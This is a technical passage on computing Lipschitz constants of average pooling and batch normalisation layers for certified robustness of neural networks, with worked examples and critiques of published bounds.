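With padding, a window at the border contains both image elements and padded zeros, so the designer has to choose what to divide by. Pauli and colleagues define average pooling so that the divisor is always the total number of positions in the window. Under this definition, the bound √n/k still holds, with n counted on the padded grid, because adding zeros does not increase a perturbation's norm.

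The alternative is to divide by the number of non-padding elements in the window, so that the zeros don't lower the means at the border. PyTorch counts the padding by default, while TensorFlow excludes it. Excluding the padding gives elements near the border larger weights, and the norm can then exceed 1.

The smallest example is one-dimensional, with three elements, kernel size 3, stride 1 and one padded zero at each end. The first and last windows contain two real elements each, so the matrix is

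```
1/2  1/2   0
1/3  1/3  1/3
 0   1/2  1/2
```

If the three elements change by 3, 5 and 3, the outputs change by 4, 11/3 and 4. The length of the change grows from √43 ≈ 6.56 to about 6.74, a factor of 1.028. This factor equals the norm of A to three decimals, since the largest eigenvalue of AAᵀ is (13 + √153)/24 ≈ 1.057 and its square root is 1.028. For 3 × 3 windows on a 3 × 3 grid, the norms of the two dimensions multiply, so the Lipschitz constant is 1.057. With the fixed divisor, the one-dimensional norm would be (1 + √2)/3 ≈ 0.805.

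The norm also exceeds 1 for longer rows. With stride 1 and this padding, there are as many outputs as inputs, and adding the same amount to every input raises every output by that amount, so the norm is at least 1. This even shift could be the worst perturbation only if all elements had the same total weight across the windows. In the example, the matrix's column sums are 5/6, 4/3 and 5/6, so a perturbation that favours the middle element is amplified more. In longer rows, the second element from each end has a total weight of 7/6, so the weights are again unequal.

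The excess is small. The square of a mean is at most the mean of the squares, so the squared length of the output change is at most the sum of the squared input changes, each multiplied by its column total. The norm is therefore at most the square root of the largest column total, which is √(4/3) ≈ 1.155 for the three elements and √(7/6) ≈ 1.080 for longer rows with the same window. In two dimensions, the totals multiply, so the bound for large grids is 7/6 ≈ 1.167 per layer.

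Excluding padding from the average can also invalidate the constant 1/k for non-overlapping windows. With 2 × 2 windows, stride 2 and padding 1, the top-left window contains only one input element and passes it on unchanged. The layer's Lipschitz constant is then 1, so using ½ gives a certified radius twice as large as the correct constant justifies.

### Rescaled average pooling

In an ordinary network, the weights after a pooling layer can grow during training to compensate for the factor 1/k. If every layer must have a Lipschitz constant of at most one, later layers can't compensate, so a network with two layers of 2 × 2 average pooling has a constant of at most ¼.

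This conflicts with the training method of Serrurier and colleagues. For two classes, their loss penalises scores below 1 for one class and above −1 for the other. A function with Lipschitz constant 1 can go from −1 to 1 over a distance of 2, but a function with constant ¼ needs a distance of 8, and many images of different classes are closer together than that. The best function for their loss also has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, so Serrurier and colleagues look for layers that do not shorten the gradient.

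Rescaled average pooling multiplies each mean by k, which is the same as dividing the sum of the window by k instead of k². If the windows don't overlap, the rows of the new matrix B are orthogonal and have length 1, so BBᵀ is the identity and the Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. Backpropagation through the layer multiplies the gradient g by Bᵀ, which preserves its length (‖Bᵀg‖ = ‖g‖). In the forward direction, the layer still erases any change that sums to zero within each window.

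When windows overlap, multiplying by k makes the norm exceed 1. With a fixed divisor, multiplying by k/√n always keeps the norm at most 1. For 3 × 3 windows with stride 2, this factor is 3/2, but the exact analysis gives a larger factor of 9/5, which brings the norm close to 1 on large grids without exceeding it.

Serrurier and colleagues use a different layer, which they call norm-preserving average pooling. It takes the square root of the average of the squared elements in a window. As printed, their formula includes the division by the number of elements, so its constant is 1/k, the same as for the plain mean. Without that division, the output is the Euclidean length of the window. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation changes this output by at most the perturbation's length, so the constant is 1. The output's gradient has length 1 wherever the window has a nonzero element.

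Rescaling helps during training because it lets the layers after the pooling reach the required scores without exceeding their Lipschitz limit of one. It does not enlarge the certified radius of a trained network. If all scores grow by a factor of k, the margin and the Lipschitz bound both grow by k, so their ratio stays the same.

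## Batch normalisation with fixed statistics

The Lipschitz constant of a pooling layer depends on the layout of its windows, while that of batch normalisation depends on values set during training. With running statistics, the batch normalisation constant is the largest value of |γ| / √(σ² + ε) over the channels, which can be far above or far below 1. If a weight layer comes directly before or after batch normalisation, the two form a single linear map whose norm can be much smaller than the product of the two layers' constants.

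### The layer as a diagonal matrix

For channel i, the formula for batch normalisation separates into a part that multiplies the input and a part that does not:

γ_i (x − μ_i) / √(σ_i² + ε) + β_i = s_i x + (β_i − s_i μ_i), where s_i = γ_i / √(σ_i² + ε).

The number s_i is the *batch-norm scale* of the channel. As Tsuzuku and colleagues point out, the bracket on the right does not depend on the input, so it cancels when one output is subtracted from another, like the offset of a linear layer.

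This step needs fixed statistics. If μ_i and σ_i² came from the current batch, they would change along with x and would not cancel.

Across the whole layer, the scaling is multiplication by a diagonal matrix D. All elements of a channel have the same scale, so a 28 × 28 channel accounts for 784 equal entries on the diagonal.

### The constant is the largest scale

Let S be the largest |s_i|, and let v = x − x′ be the difference between two inputs. If the index i now runs over single elements, then for any p ≥ 1

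|s₁v₁|^p + |s₂v₂|^p + … ≤ S^p (|v₁|^p + |v₂|^p + …).

Taking the p-th root gives ‖Dv‖_p ≤ S‖v‖_p. The maximum norm obeys the same bound, because no |s_i v_i| exceeds S times the largest |v_i|. To reach the bound, change a single element in a channel whose scale has absolute value S. The input moves by t and the output by St. Hence, in every p-norm,

L = max |γ_i| / √(σ_i² + ε).

*Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) gives this constant, without ε, for the 1-norm, the Euclidean norm and the maximum norm. The pooling constants changed with the norm because pooling copies or merges elements, but batch normalisation keeps every element separate, so the choice of norm doesn't affect its constant.

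The layer scales any perturbation confined to one channel by that channel's factor, whether it affects one element or all 784. For the channel with the largest scale, this factor is S. Because the layer multiplies every input by the same matrix, its local Lipschitz constant around any input equals the global one.

A lemma in Than (2025), *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, gives a different value. It leaves out γ and takes the constant to be the Euclidean norm of the vector with entries 1/√(σ_i² + ε). These are the diagonal entries of the layer's matrix without γ, and the spectral norm of that matrix is only the largest of them. Than's value is therefore a valid upper bound but not the constant itself. For 512 inputs of equal variance, it is too large by a factor of √512 ≈ 22.6.

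### A layer with three channels

The following table shows a layer with three channels. The values ignore ε, but including an ε of 0.00001 would change them by less than 0.1%.

| Channel | γ | Variance σ² | Scale | Standard deviation of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The layer's constant is 5, which comes from channel 2, the channel with the smallest variance and also the smallest γ. Channel 3 has the largest γ and the most widely spread output, yet it does not enlarge a perturbation. Normalisation controls the spread of the outputs over the training data, but it can still enlarge perturbations. To bring a channel with a small spread up to the required spread, the layer has to multiply that channel by a large number, and it multiplies a perturbation by the same number.

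Several shortcuts give the wrong constant for this layer. The largest γ, 2, and the average of the three scales, about 2.67, are both too small. Dividing the largest γ by the smallest standard deviation gives 2 / 0.1 = 20, which is sound but four times as large as necessary, because the two numbers belong to different channels. A test that perturbs the three channels equally would measure √(30/3) ≈ 3.16 and miss the worst case.

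A test on a freshly created network would also miss this error. PyTorch starts every channel with γ = 1 and a stored variance of 1, so all scales are just below 1 before training. A program that omits batch normalisation therefore still returns a sound bound, and the error can appear only after training changes γ and σ².

Power iteration can go wrong in a similar way. For the three-channel layer, each step multiplies the entries of the vector by 4, 25 and 1, so (1, 1, 1) becomes (4, 25, 1), then (16, 625, 1), and after rescaling it approaches (0, 1, 0). Tsuzuku and colleagues save time by keeping this vector from one training step to the next, but found that it gets stuck there. If the scale of channel 1 later rose from 2 to 8, power iteration starting from exactly (0, 1, 0) would still return 5. They add a small perturbation to the vector at every step to prevent this. A trained layer on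 its own doesn't need power iteration, because its largest scale can be found directly from the stored values.

### Epsilon and dead channels

The constant ε sets the only ceiling on the scale. Since σ² cannot be negative,

|s_i| ≤ |γ_i| / √ε,

with equality if the variance is zero. PyTorch uses ε = 0.00001 by default, which allows a scale of up to 316 times |γ|. The default in Keras, the high-level interface of TensorFlow, is 0.001, and the ceiling there is about 32 times |γ|. A program that computes the bound therefore has to read ε from the model instead of assuming a value. Leaving ε out, as Gouk and colleagues do in their formula, makes each scale slightly larger and is sound, but the bound becomes infinite as soon as a channel with nonzero γ has zero variance.

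Such a channel is called dead if its value is the same for every training input. Its stored variance is a moving average, so it falls towards zero gradually. By default, PyTorch gives each new batch a weight of one tenth, so if a channel with a stored variance of 1 stops varying, the stored value is below 0.00001 after 110 batches. From then on, the scale is more than 220 times |γ|.

Whether this enormous factor is real depends on why the channel is dead.

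- *The weights that feed the channel are all zero.* No perturbation of the layer's input can then reach the channel. The factor of 316 multiplies zero, and the large scale is harmless.
- *The weights respond only to something that never varies in the training data.* Suppose that the top-left pixel is black in every training picture, and that a channel of the first layer consists of that pixel alone with weight 1. Brightening the pixel by 0.01 changes the normalised value by 3.16 · |γ|. The amplification is real, even though no training picture shows it.
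- *A ReLU before the batch normalisation outputs zero for all training inputs.* An unusual input may still switch the ReLU on, and the normalisation then magnifies its output. A global bound has to include the factor. A local bound can drop it if no permitted input switches the ReLU on.

If γ is zero, the scale is zero whatever the variance, and the channel outputs the constant β. A bound that computes each layer's constant separately uses only the scale for batch normalisation, so it includes the full factor even when the channel's weights are zero. The calculation must combine the weights and scales to distinguish this harmless case from the others.

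### Folding

*Folding* merges batch normalisation into an adjacent linear layer. If the normalisation follows a layer Wx + b, the two together compute

D(Wx + b − μ) + β = (DW)x + D(b − μ) + β,

where μ and β are now vectors. The result is an ordinary linear layer with weight matrix DW, in which each row of W is multiplied by the scale of its channel. For a convolution, this means multiplying the whole kernel of each output channel by that channel's scale.

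If the batch normalisation comes first, its scales multiply the columns instead, and the weight matrix becomes WD. With zero padding, the convolution inserts its zeros after the normalisation, so the offset near the border differs from the offset in the middle of the grid. Offsets do not affect the Lipschitz constant, which is still ‖WD‖.

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, recommend folding for Lipschitz calculations and note that it is common practice when deploying a trained network. Folding needs fixed statistics, because batch normalisation is affine only when its statistics come from a running average. They incorrectly call it affine when the statistics come from the current mini-batch as well.

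The folded norm never exceeds the product of the separate norms. For every vector v,

‖DWv‖ ≤ S ‖Wv‖ ≤ S ‖W‖ ‖v‖,

so ‖DW‖ ≤ S‖W‖. The proof for WD is the same with the two steps exchanged. A bound in the other direction limits how much folding can gain. If s is the smallest absolute scale in the layer, then ‖DWv‖ ≥ s‖Wv‖, and choosing the v that W stretches most gives ‖DW‖ ≥ s‖W‖. The product is therefore at most S/s times the folded norm. For the three-channel layer above, this ratio is 5. If all scales have the same absolute value, the product is exact and folding gains nothing.

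Folding also doesn't tighten the bound when the neighbour is a pooling layer. Pooling applies the same operation to every channel, so the combined constant for channel i is |s_i| times the pooling constant. The largest of these values equals the product of the two layers' constants.

### Why the separate bound is loose

Take a weight layer with the matrix

```
1    0
0   0.01
```

and two uncorrelated inputs with variance 1. The outputs have variances 1 and 0.0001. If γ is 1 in both channels and ε is negligible, the scales are 1 and 100. The weight matrix has norm 1 and the batch normalisation has constant 100, so the separate bound is 100. The folded matrix is the identity, with norm 1. With ε = 0.00001, the separate bound is about 95 and the folded norm is still almost exactly 1.

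The separate bound combines the first channel's large weight with the second channel's large scale, although no signal passes through both. The second channel's scale is large because its weight is small, so this mismatch tends to arise whenever the rows of a weight matrix have very different lengths.

To see this in general, let w_i be row i of the weight matrix and suppose again that the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. The variance of output i is then ‖w_i‖². Ignoring ε, its scale is γ_i / ‖w_i‖, and the folded row is

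γ_i w_i / ‖w_i‖.

Row i of the folded matrix has length |γ_i|, regardless of the original row's length. The spectral norm of a matrix lies between the length of its longest row and the square root of the sum of its squared row lengths. For the folded matrix, both limits depend only on the γ's. The separate bound has no such limit. As a single row shrinks, the largest scale grows while ‖W‖ may stay the same, so only ε keeps the bound from growing indefinitely.

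*Weight normalisation*, which needs no statistics of the data, also divides each row by its own length and multiplies it by a learned factor. Tsuzuku and colleagues apply the same formula to it, replacing the standard deviation with the row length ‖w_i‖.

Real inputs are correlated, so the folded norm itself can be large. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and a channel computes their difference, with weights 1 and −1. The difference has variance 1 + 1 − 2 · 0.99 = 0.02, so with γ = 1 the scale is 1/√0.02 ≈ 7.07. The weight row has length √2, and the folded row has length 10. Brightening one pixel by t/√2 and darkening the other by the same amount moves the input by t and the normalised output by 10t. The variance is small because neighbouring pixels rarely differ in this way in the training data, but an attacker can choose such a perturbation.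 Folding removes slack from the bound but leaves the amplification that the network really performs.

In the maximum norm, where only the row sums of absolute values matter, folding takes hardly any extra work. The folded norm is the largest product of a row's sum and its own scale. The separate bound multiplies the largest sum by the largest scale, even if they belong to different rows. For the matrix above, the row products are 1 · 1 and 0.01 · 100, so the folded norm is 1, while the separate bound is 1 · 100 = 100.

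### Folding past a ReLU

In many networks, a batch normalisation layer does not directly follow a weight layer. Gouk and colleagues describe the usual residual block as two convolutions, each preceded by batch normalisation and a ReLU. The first normalisation in such a block receives the sum x + f(x) from the previous block, and a ReLU separates it from the next convolution.

Its scales can nevertheless move into that convolution, because a positive factor passes through a ReLU unchanged. Write the normalisation of one channel as sx + c. If s is positive,

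ReLU(sx + c) = s · ReLU(x + c/s),

and if s is negative,

ReLU(sx + c) = |s| · ReLU(−x + c/|s|).

Reversing a sign and adding an offset preserve distances, and the ReLU does not increase them. Only the factor |s| can increase distances, and the next weight layer W can absorb it into its columns. Changing the signs of columns does not affect the spectral norm, so the sequence of batch normalisation, ReLU and weight layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖WD‖. A channel with s = 0 outputs a constant and corresponds to a column of zeros in WD.

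The bound ‖WD‖ is again never larger than S‖W‖. For example, if the scales are 1 and 100 and the next layer multiplies the two channels by 1 and 0.01, then ‖WD‖ is 1 while S‖W‖ is 100. The argument relies on the shape of the ReLU and fails for functions such as the sigmoid.

A batch normalisation layer between two weight layers can be folded into either of them, but each scale may be counted only once. Counting the scales twice makes the bound too small when they are below 1.

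### Scales in trained networks

Two experiments partly show how large these factors become in practice. Gouk and colleagues trained versions of VGG19, a 19-layer relative of VGG-16, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They plotted the norm of every layer for several training methods, but left out the network with batch normalisation because its constants varied too much. Many were over ten times as large as those from the other methods, and some were a tenth as large.

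They do not state whether these constants describe the weight layers, the normalisation layers or both. If the constants describe only the weight layers, large differences between them are weak evidence about the network's sensitivity, because the normalisation scales can compensate for weight rows with large or small norms.

Than trained ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on the same photographs and recorded the variance of the inputs to its batch normalisation layers. The variance rose far above 1 in several layers. The product of 1/σ over the 20 normalisation layers was about 10⁻²⁵, equivalent to a typical standard deviation σ of 18 and a factor of 0.056 per layer. Than concludes that normalisation reduces a network's Lipschitz constant exponentially with the number of normalisation layers.

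This product cannot be used as a factor in a certificate. It leaves out γ, which Than acknowledges as a limitation of the analysis, and it uses only one value of σ per layer, while the constant depends on the channel with the largest scale. Suppose that 63 of a layer's 64 channels have a standard deviation of 18 and the last has 0.1. With γ = 1, the average variance of about 319 would give a constant of 0.056, but the layer's actual constant is 10.

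The batch-norm scales are not reported for either experiment, but they are easy to compute for a saved model, since each requires only its channel's stored γ and σ² and the layer's ε. The folded norm takes more work to compute but is more informative. In the two-channel example above, the largest scale is 100, yet the weight layer and the normalisation together do not enlarge any perturbation.

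## Batch normalisation with batch statistics

During training, batch normalisation uses the statistics of the current batch. This makes it a nonlinear map from whole batches to whole batches, and its Lipschitz constant is no longer the largest batch-norm scale. The global constant is |γ|/√ε, where |γ| is the largest of any channel, and no finite constant exists without ε. In a stack of such layers, the sensitivity can grow exponentially with depth even if no weight matrix increases the norm of its input.

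### The derivative for one channel

Let x₁, …, x_n be the values of one channel across a batch, where n is now the number of these values rather than the number of pooling-window overlaps. In a convolutional network, every grid position of every image contributes one value. Let s = √(σ² + ε) be the divisor and z_i = (x_i − μ)/s the normalised values. The layer outputs γz_i + β.

A change in x_j affects z_i through the mean and the divisor, and also directly if i = j. The mean changes at the rate 1/n. The variance changes at the rate 2(x_j − μ)/n, so s changes at the rate (x_j − μ)/(ns) = z_j/n. The quotient rule then gives

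∂z_i/∂x_j = (1/s) (δ_ij − 1/n − z_i z_j/n),

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. With **1** for the vector of ones, the whole matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, is

J = (1/s) (I − **11**ᵀ/n − zzᵀ/n).

The layer's Jacobian is γJ. Than derives the same matrix for layer normalisation, which applies the formula to the features of a single example instead of to one feature across the batch.

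How much J stretches a small change depends on its direction:

- Adding the same amount to every value has no effect, because the mean absorbs it.
- Spreading the values further apart in proportion, which means moving along z, gives the factor ε/s³. The divisor grows with the spread and cancels almost all of the change.
- Any change perpendicular to both **1** and z gives the factor 1/s.

For the batch (1, 1, −1, −1) with a negligible ε, s = 1 and z equals the batch. If the first value rises by a small t, the first output rises by t/2 and the second falls by t/2. With fixed statistics and the same divisor, the first output would rise by t and the second would not change. But if the first value rises by t and the second falls by t, the layer passes on the full change to both outputs.

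For a batch of three or more values, the norm of the layer's Jacobian is |γ|/s, which is also the Lipschitz constant of a layer with the same variance held fixed. With batch statistics, this bound holds only for infinitesimal changes to the input, because a larger change can reduce s.

### The global constant

The divisor is smallest when all n values are equal. Then σ² and z are zero, s is √ε, and J becomes (I − **11**ᵀ/n)/√ε, whose norm is 1/√ε for any batch with at least two values. No other batch gives a larger norm. Adding up small steps along a straight line between two batches, as for max-pooling, turns this into a bound for changes of any size:

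L = |γ|/√ε.

Channels do not share statistics, so for a whole layer the largest |γ| counts.

With batch statistics, the exact Lipschitz constant of the normalisation step is 1/√ε, whatever the training data, because the set of all possible batches includes those with zero variance. Roulet and Harchaoui prove a bound of 2/√ε for this step, which is sound but twice the exact value. If the layer uses running statistics instead, 1/√ε is only an upper bound, and most trained channels stay well below it.

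Without ε, the batch (t, 0, 0, 0) normalises to (√3, −1/√3, −1/√3, −1/√3) for every positive t, and every sign flips when t becomes negative. Going from t to −t moves the input by 2t and the output by 4, so the ratio is 2/t, which grows without limit as t approaches 0. Gradient sampling along this line would miss the problem, because the output is constant on each side of the jump and the measured gradient is zero. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) observes that layer normalisation is also not Lipschitz without ε, and that its constant is very large with the usual small ε.

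A local bound can be much better. The centred values form a vector of length √n · σ, and centring never lengthens a perturbation, so a perturbation of length r lowers σ by at most r/√n. As long as r is below √n · σ, the local constant within that distance is at most

|γ| / √((σ − r/√n)² + ε).

For 100 values with standard deviation 1 and a perturbation of length r = 1, the bound is about 1.11 · |γ|. It applies to one particular batch, and each layer needs its own r because earlier layers may have enlarged the perturbation.

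### Exponential growth with depth

In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) study whether the factors of several layers actually multiply, which the exact constant of one layer does not settle. They use a simple network whose input is a batch written as a k × k matrix, with one row per example and one column per feature. Each of the m layers multiplies the batch by an orthogonal matrix and then divides every column by its length. Orthogonal matrices preserve length, so the network would have a Lipschitz constant of 1 without the normalisation. The main theorem leaves out activation functions, mean subtraction and ε.

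The theorem states that for every k ≥ 2 there are positive constants C and c such that, for every depth m, some choice of orthogonal weights gives

L ≥ C · e^(cm).

The distance between two batches is the Euclidean length of their difference over all entries. The proof constructs two nearby batches that the network maps to outputs that are farther apart.

1. *The starting pair.* The batch X₀ has columns of length 1 that are almost parallel, with inner products 1 − τ for a tiny τ. Its smallest singular value is √τ. Replacing that singular value with zero gives a second batch Y₀ at distance √τ, in which the columns are linearly dependent. X₀ has rank k and Y₀ has rank k − 1.

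2. *Spreading the columns of X₀.* For columns of length 1, the number det(XᵀX)^(1/k) is 0 if they are dependent and 1 if they are perpendicular. By an inequality of Meterez and colleagues, a random rotation followed by normalisation increases this number on average. Some rotation must do at least as well as the average, so Soleymani and colleagues pick such a rotation for every layer. Until the columns are nearly perpendicular, each layer multiplies the number by at least a fixed r > 1.

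3. *The rank of Y₀ never recovers.* Rotating a matrix and rescaling its columns cannot raise its rank. A matrix of lower rank is at least as far from the final X as the smallest singular value of that X, which is bounded away from zero once the columns are nearly perpendicular.

4. *The ratio.* The two outputs are thus at least a fixed distance apart. A deeper network can start from a smaller τ, which shrinks exponentially with m, so the ratio of output distance to input distance grows exponentially.

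The result extends to mean subtraction if the batch has at least k + 1 examples, and it still holds when a ReLU is added. Every normalised value in this network lies between −1 and 1, so an offset β of 2 keeps all values positive. The ReLU then changes nothing, and the next layer's mean subtraction removes the offset. Soleymani and colleagues also construct a misclassification from the pair by adding a linear classifier whose boundary lies halfway between the two outputs. The margin of Y₀ does not shrink with depth, yet an exponentially small perturbation changes its class.

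Such pairs are rare. In a numerical test with k = 2, the ratio for the constructed pair grew exponentially with depth, while the median and the 95th percentile for random nearby pairs stayed almost constant.

Without ε, the exponential bound is correct but understates the problem, since even a single layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Take two examples, (cos a, cos a) and (sin a, −sin a), with a small angle a > 0. The orthogonal map that sends (u, v) to (u + v, u − v)/√2 turns them into (√2 cos a, 0) and (0, √2 sin a), and normalising the columns gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). Replacing a with −a moves the input by 2√2 · sin a but moves the output by 2, because the second output becomes (0, −1). The ratio of output change to input change is therefore unbounded as a approaches zero.

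Depth matters once ε is present and each layer has a finite constant. Soleymani and colleagues remark that their conclusion carries over qualitatively, and a simpler example confirms it. Let every weight matrix be the identity, with γ = 1 and β = 0, and consider a feature that is equal for all examples in the batch. Every layer maps it to zero and has derivative factor 1/√ε there, so m layers have the constant

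L = ε^(−m/2),

exactly the product of the single-layer constants. With ε = 0.00001, changing four equal values by (t, −t, 0, 0) with t = 0.000001 produces outputs of about ±0.0003 after one layer, ±0.1 after two and ±1.41 after three. The growth then stops, because normalised values have a standard deviation of at most 1. Only ever smaller perturbations experience the full factor in deeper networks.

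### What changes when the statistics are fixed

The mechanism needs a divisor that depends on the batch. With running statistics, both batches pass through the same affine map, and the simple network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of each layer's largest batch-norm scale. If no scale exceeds 1, the constant is at most 1 at any depth. If some scales are large, the network may be very sensitive, but one can see this from the stored values without the theorem. The theorem therefore gives no lower bound for a classifier with fixed statistics, which is the case Tsuzuku and colleagues assume when they treat μ and σ as constants.

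The perturbations also differ, since a certified radius concerns a change to one image, whereas the theorem allows every example in the batch to change. If a deployed network used batch statistics, its prediction for one image would depend on the other images in the batch, so a radius would be valid only for a specified batch.

### Noise experiments on images

Soleymani and colleagues also tested whether rank matters for real images. They treated an image as a matrix of pixels and compared four kinds of noise: independent noise in every pixel, one random offset per row, one per column, and changes to the image's singular values only. Changing only the singular values keeps the image within its original row and column spaces, whereas independent pixel noise raises its rank. Most of the energy of a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image lies in its first few singular components, so these images are close to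 low rank.

The experiments used a pretrained 56-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and small convolutional networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). For the 28 × 28 MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, every perturbation was scaled to Euclidean length 28σ, where σ is the noise level, and the pixels were then clipped to the permitted range. The results are curves over a range of noise levels. At equal noise levels, singular-value noise generally reduced accuracy, confidence and margin more slowly than the other three kinds of noise.

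This fits the prediction only in part. Row and column offsets often left the rank measures unchanged or lowered them, yet they did much more damage than singular-value noise. An increase in rank therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the offsets do introduce directions that the original image lacks. The theorem also concerns the rank of a batch of examples, whereas the experiment measured the rank of a single image. If the networks used running statistics, as is usual after training, the mechanism in the theorem was absent.

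On images of digits and clothing, networks with batch normalisation often stayed accurate under weak noise but lost accuracy more abruptly beyond a moderate noise level, while matched networks without it degraded gradually. This suggests that batch normalisation affects robustness to noise, but the comparison doesn't measure a Lipschitz constant.

### Does normalisation limit capacity?

The theorem of exponential growth seems to contradict Than's claim of an exponential reduction. Than starts from networks without normalisation. If every weight matrix is a multiple a_i of the identity, the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is the product of the a_i, so a family of networks with weight norms above 1 includes some with exponentially large constants. Normalisation multiplies the upper bound by roughly 1/σ per layer, which is small if the variances are large. In Than's ResNet18, the product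 of the weight norms is about 10⁵⁰, and the normalisation factor is the 10⁻²⁵ mentioned earlier.

The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Than proves an upper bound for fixed statistics with large variances. Soleymani and colleagues prove a lower bound for statistics computed from the batch, using batches with almost no variation in some direction. The same factor 1/s shrinks perturbations when the divisor s is above 1 and enlarges them when s is below 1. Than also compares normalised networks with networks whose weights stretch their inputs, whereas Soleymani and colleagues use orthogonal weights, which do not.

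Than's conclusion is too strong as a general statement about capacity. Even at face value, the two figures for ResNet18 multiply to 10²⁵, which is too large for a useful certificate. The figures are also not independent, because doubling a weight matrix doubles the standard deviation of its outputs, and normalisation then undoes the increase. Most importantly, the analysis leaves out γ, which can undo the reduction. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) point out in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* that, for any given data, setting γ equal to the standard deviation can reproduce the activations of the network without normalisation. With fixed statistics, γ = √(σ² + ε) and β = μ make the layer the identity for every input. A family with freely learned γ and β therefore still contains every function in the unnormalised family.

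Than's argument for layer normalisation has a further gap. Than bounds the layer's Lipschitz constant by the inverse of the smallest divisor over all inputs, but an input with equal features has zero variance, so the smallest divisor is √ε. The global bound is then 1/√ε per layer, and a smaller bound requires restricting the inputs to those with large variance.

### Sensitivity to weights

Batch normalisation owes much of its reputation for smoothing to a 2018 paper by Santurkar and colleagues, which concerns the training loss. Training adjusts the weights on given data, so what matters there is how quickly the loss changes with the weights. A certificate instead depends on how quickly the scores change with the input when the weights are fixed.

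Their main inequality follows from the Jacobian above. Insert one batch normalisation layer after a linear layer, ignore ε, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs of the new layer for one channel. Backpropagation multiplies g by γJ. Since the bracket in J is now a projection, the squared length of the result is

(γ²/σ²) · (‖g‖² − (**1**ᵀg)²/n − (zᵀg)²/n).

The two subtracted terms can only flatten the loss. The factor in front flattens it further if σ exceeds |γ| and steepens it if σ is smaller. Santurkar and colleagues report that σ tends to be large in practice, and they derive a similar worst-case bound for the gradient with respect to the weights.

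In their experiments with a VGG network on CIFAR-10, they moved the weights along the gradient and recorded how much the loss and the gradient changed. Normalisation made the gradient far more stable, by a factor of nearly 100 early in training. Without data augmentation, test accuracy was 83% with normalisation and 80% without it.

Those measurements were taken during ordinary training. In the worst case, sensitivity to the weights can also grow exponentially with depth. Soleymani and colleagues prove this by fixing the input and encoding their two nearby batches in the first weight matrix, so that a tiny change in the weights has the same effect as the earlier change in the input. This is consistent with the 2018 inequality, because its factor γ²/σ² becomes large when σ is small.

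The sensitivity to weights can also change while the sensitivity to inputs stays the same. If ε is negligible, doubling the weights before a batch normalisation layer leaves its output unchanged for every batch, so the sensitivity to inputs is unchanged too. The sensitivity to those weights halves, because a given change is half as large relative to the weights. A smoother training loss is therefore no evidence that a network has a smaller Lipschitz constant with respect to its input.

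## Why estimates leave these layers out

Many papers that bound or limit a network's Lipschitz constant have no factor for pooling or batch normalisation, and later authors often say that these papers "ignore" the layers. The word covers four different practices:

- *Assuming a constant of one.* The network contains the layer, but the bound has no factor for it.
- *Removing the layer.* The researchers take the layer out of the network before they train and analyse it.
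- *Studying networks without the layer.* The theorem covers only networks made of weight layers and simple activation functions.
- *Regularising the weights.* Training keeps the weight norms small, but the researchers don't claim a bound for the trained network.

Leaving a layer out can make a certificate unsound only if the estimate assumes that the layer's Lipschitz constant is one and the real constant is larger. If researchers remove the layer from the network, their certificate is valid for the network that remains. A theorem about networks without the layer is also correct, but anyone who applies its formula to a network with the layer is assuming a constant of one. Regularisation alone produces no certificate.

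### Max-pooling as a contraction

The assumption that max-pooling never increases distances is as old as the research on adversarial examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that tiny perturbations can change a classifier's output, and proposed multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants to measure how unstable a network is. They justified the assumption by stating that max-pooling's Jacobian is a projection onto some of the input coordinates. This fails when pooling windows overlap, because the Jacobian can then copy one coordinate into several outputs.

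Szegedy and colleagues used AlexNet as their example, and its pooling windows overlap. They list upper bounds from 2.75 to 11 for its eight weight layers. These multiply to about 793,000, and a valid product bound needs a further factor of 8 for the three pooling layers. They do not compute a certified radius, but they write that small bounds guarantee the absence of adversarial examples. That guarantee fails when pooling windows overlap and the bound includes no factor for them.

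The same passage also leaves out a normalisation layer. Contrast normalisation, which AlexNet used before batch normalisation existed, divides a vector x by (ε + ‖x‖²)^γ, where γ is a fixed exponent. Szegedy and colleagues bound its Lipschitz constant by ε^(−γ), which is above 1 whenever ε is below 1. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, the bound is 10. They still conclude that the norms of the convolutional and fully connected layers are enough for the estimate. Leaving the layer out was probably harmless for AlexNet, which used ε = 2 and γ = 0.75, giving a bound of about 0.59.

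Four years later, Bartlett and colleagues stated the missing condition that max-pooling has constant 1 if its windows divide the input into non-overlapping groups. In *LOTOS*, a paper on training several networks that do not all fail on the same adversarial examples, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) still list max-pooling among the components with constant 1, without mentioning overlap. They use this to argue that limiting the weight norms controls the constant of networks such as ResNet-18.

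The standard ResNet-18 for large photographs has one max-pooling layer, whose 3 × 3 windows and stride of 2 give it a Lipschitz constant of 2. These experiments used the small CIFAR images, and versions of ResNet-18 for those images usually have no max-pooling, so the mistake may not have affected the results. The experiments also measured robustness with attacks, so they produced no certificates that the mistake could invalidate.

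### Parseval networks and spectral regularisation

In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues wrote that two earlier papers had ignored batch normalisation despite its effect on the Lipschitz constant. This criticism has to be considered separately for each paper.

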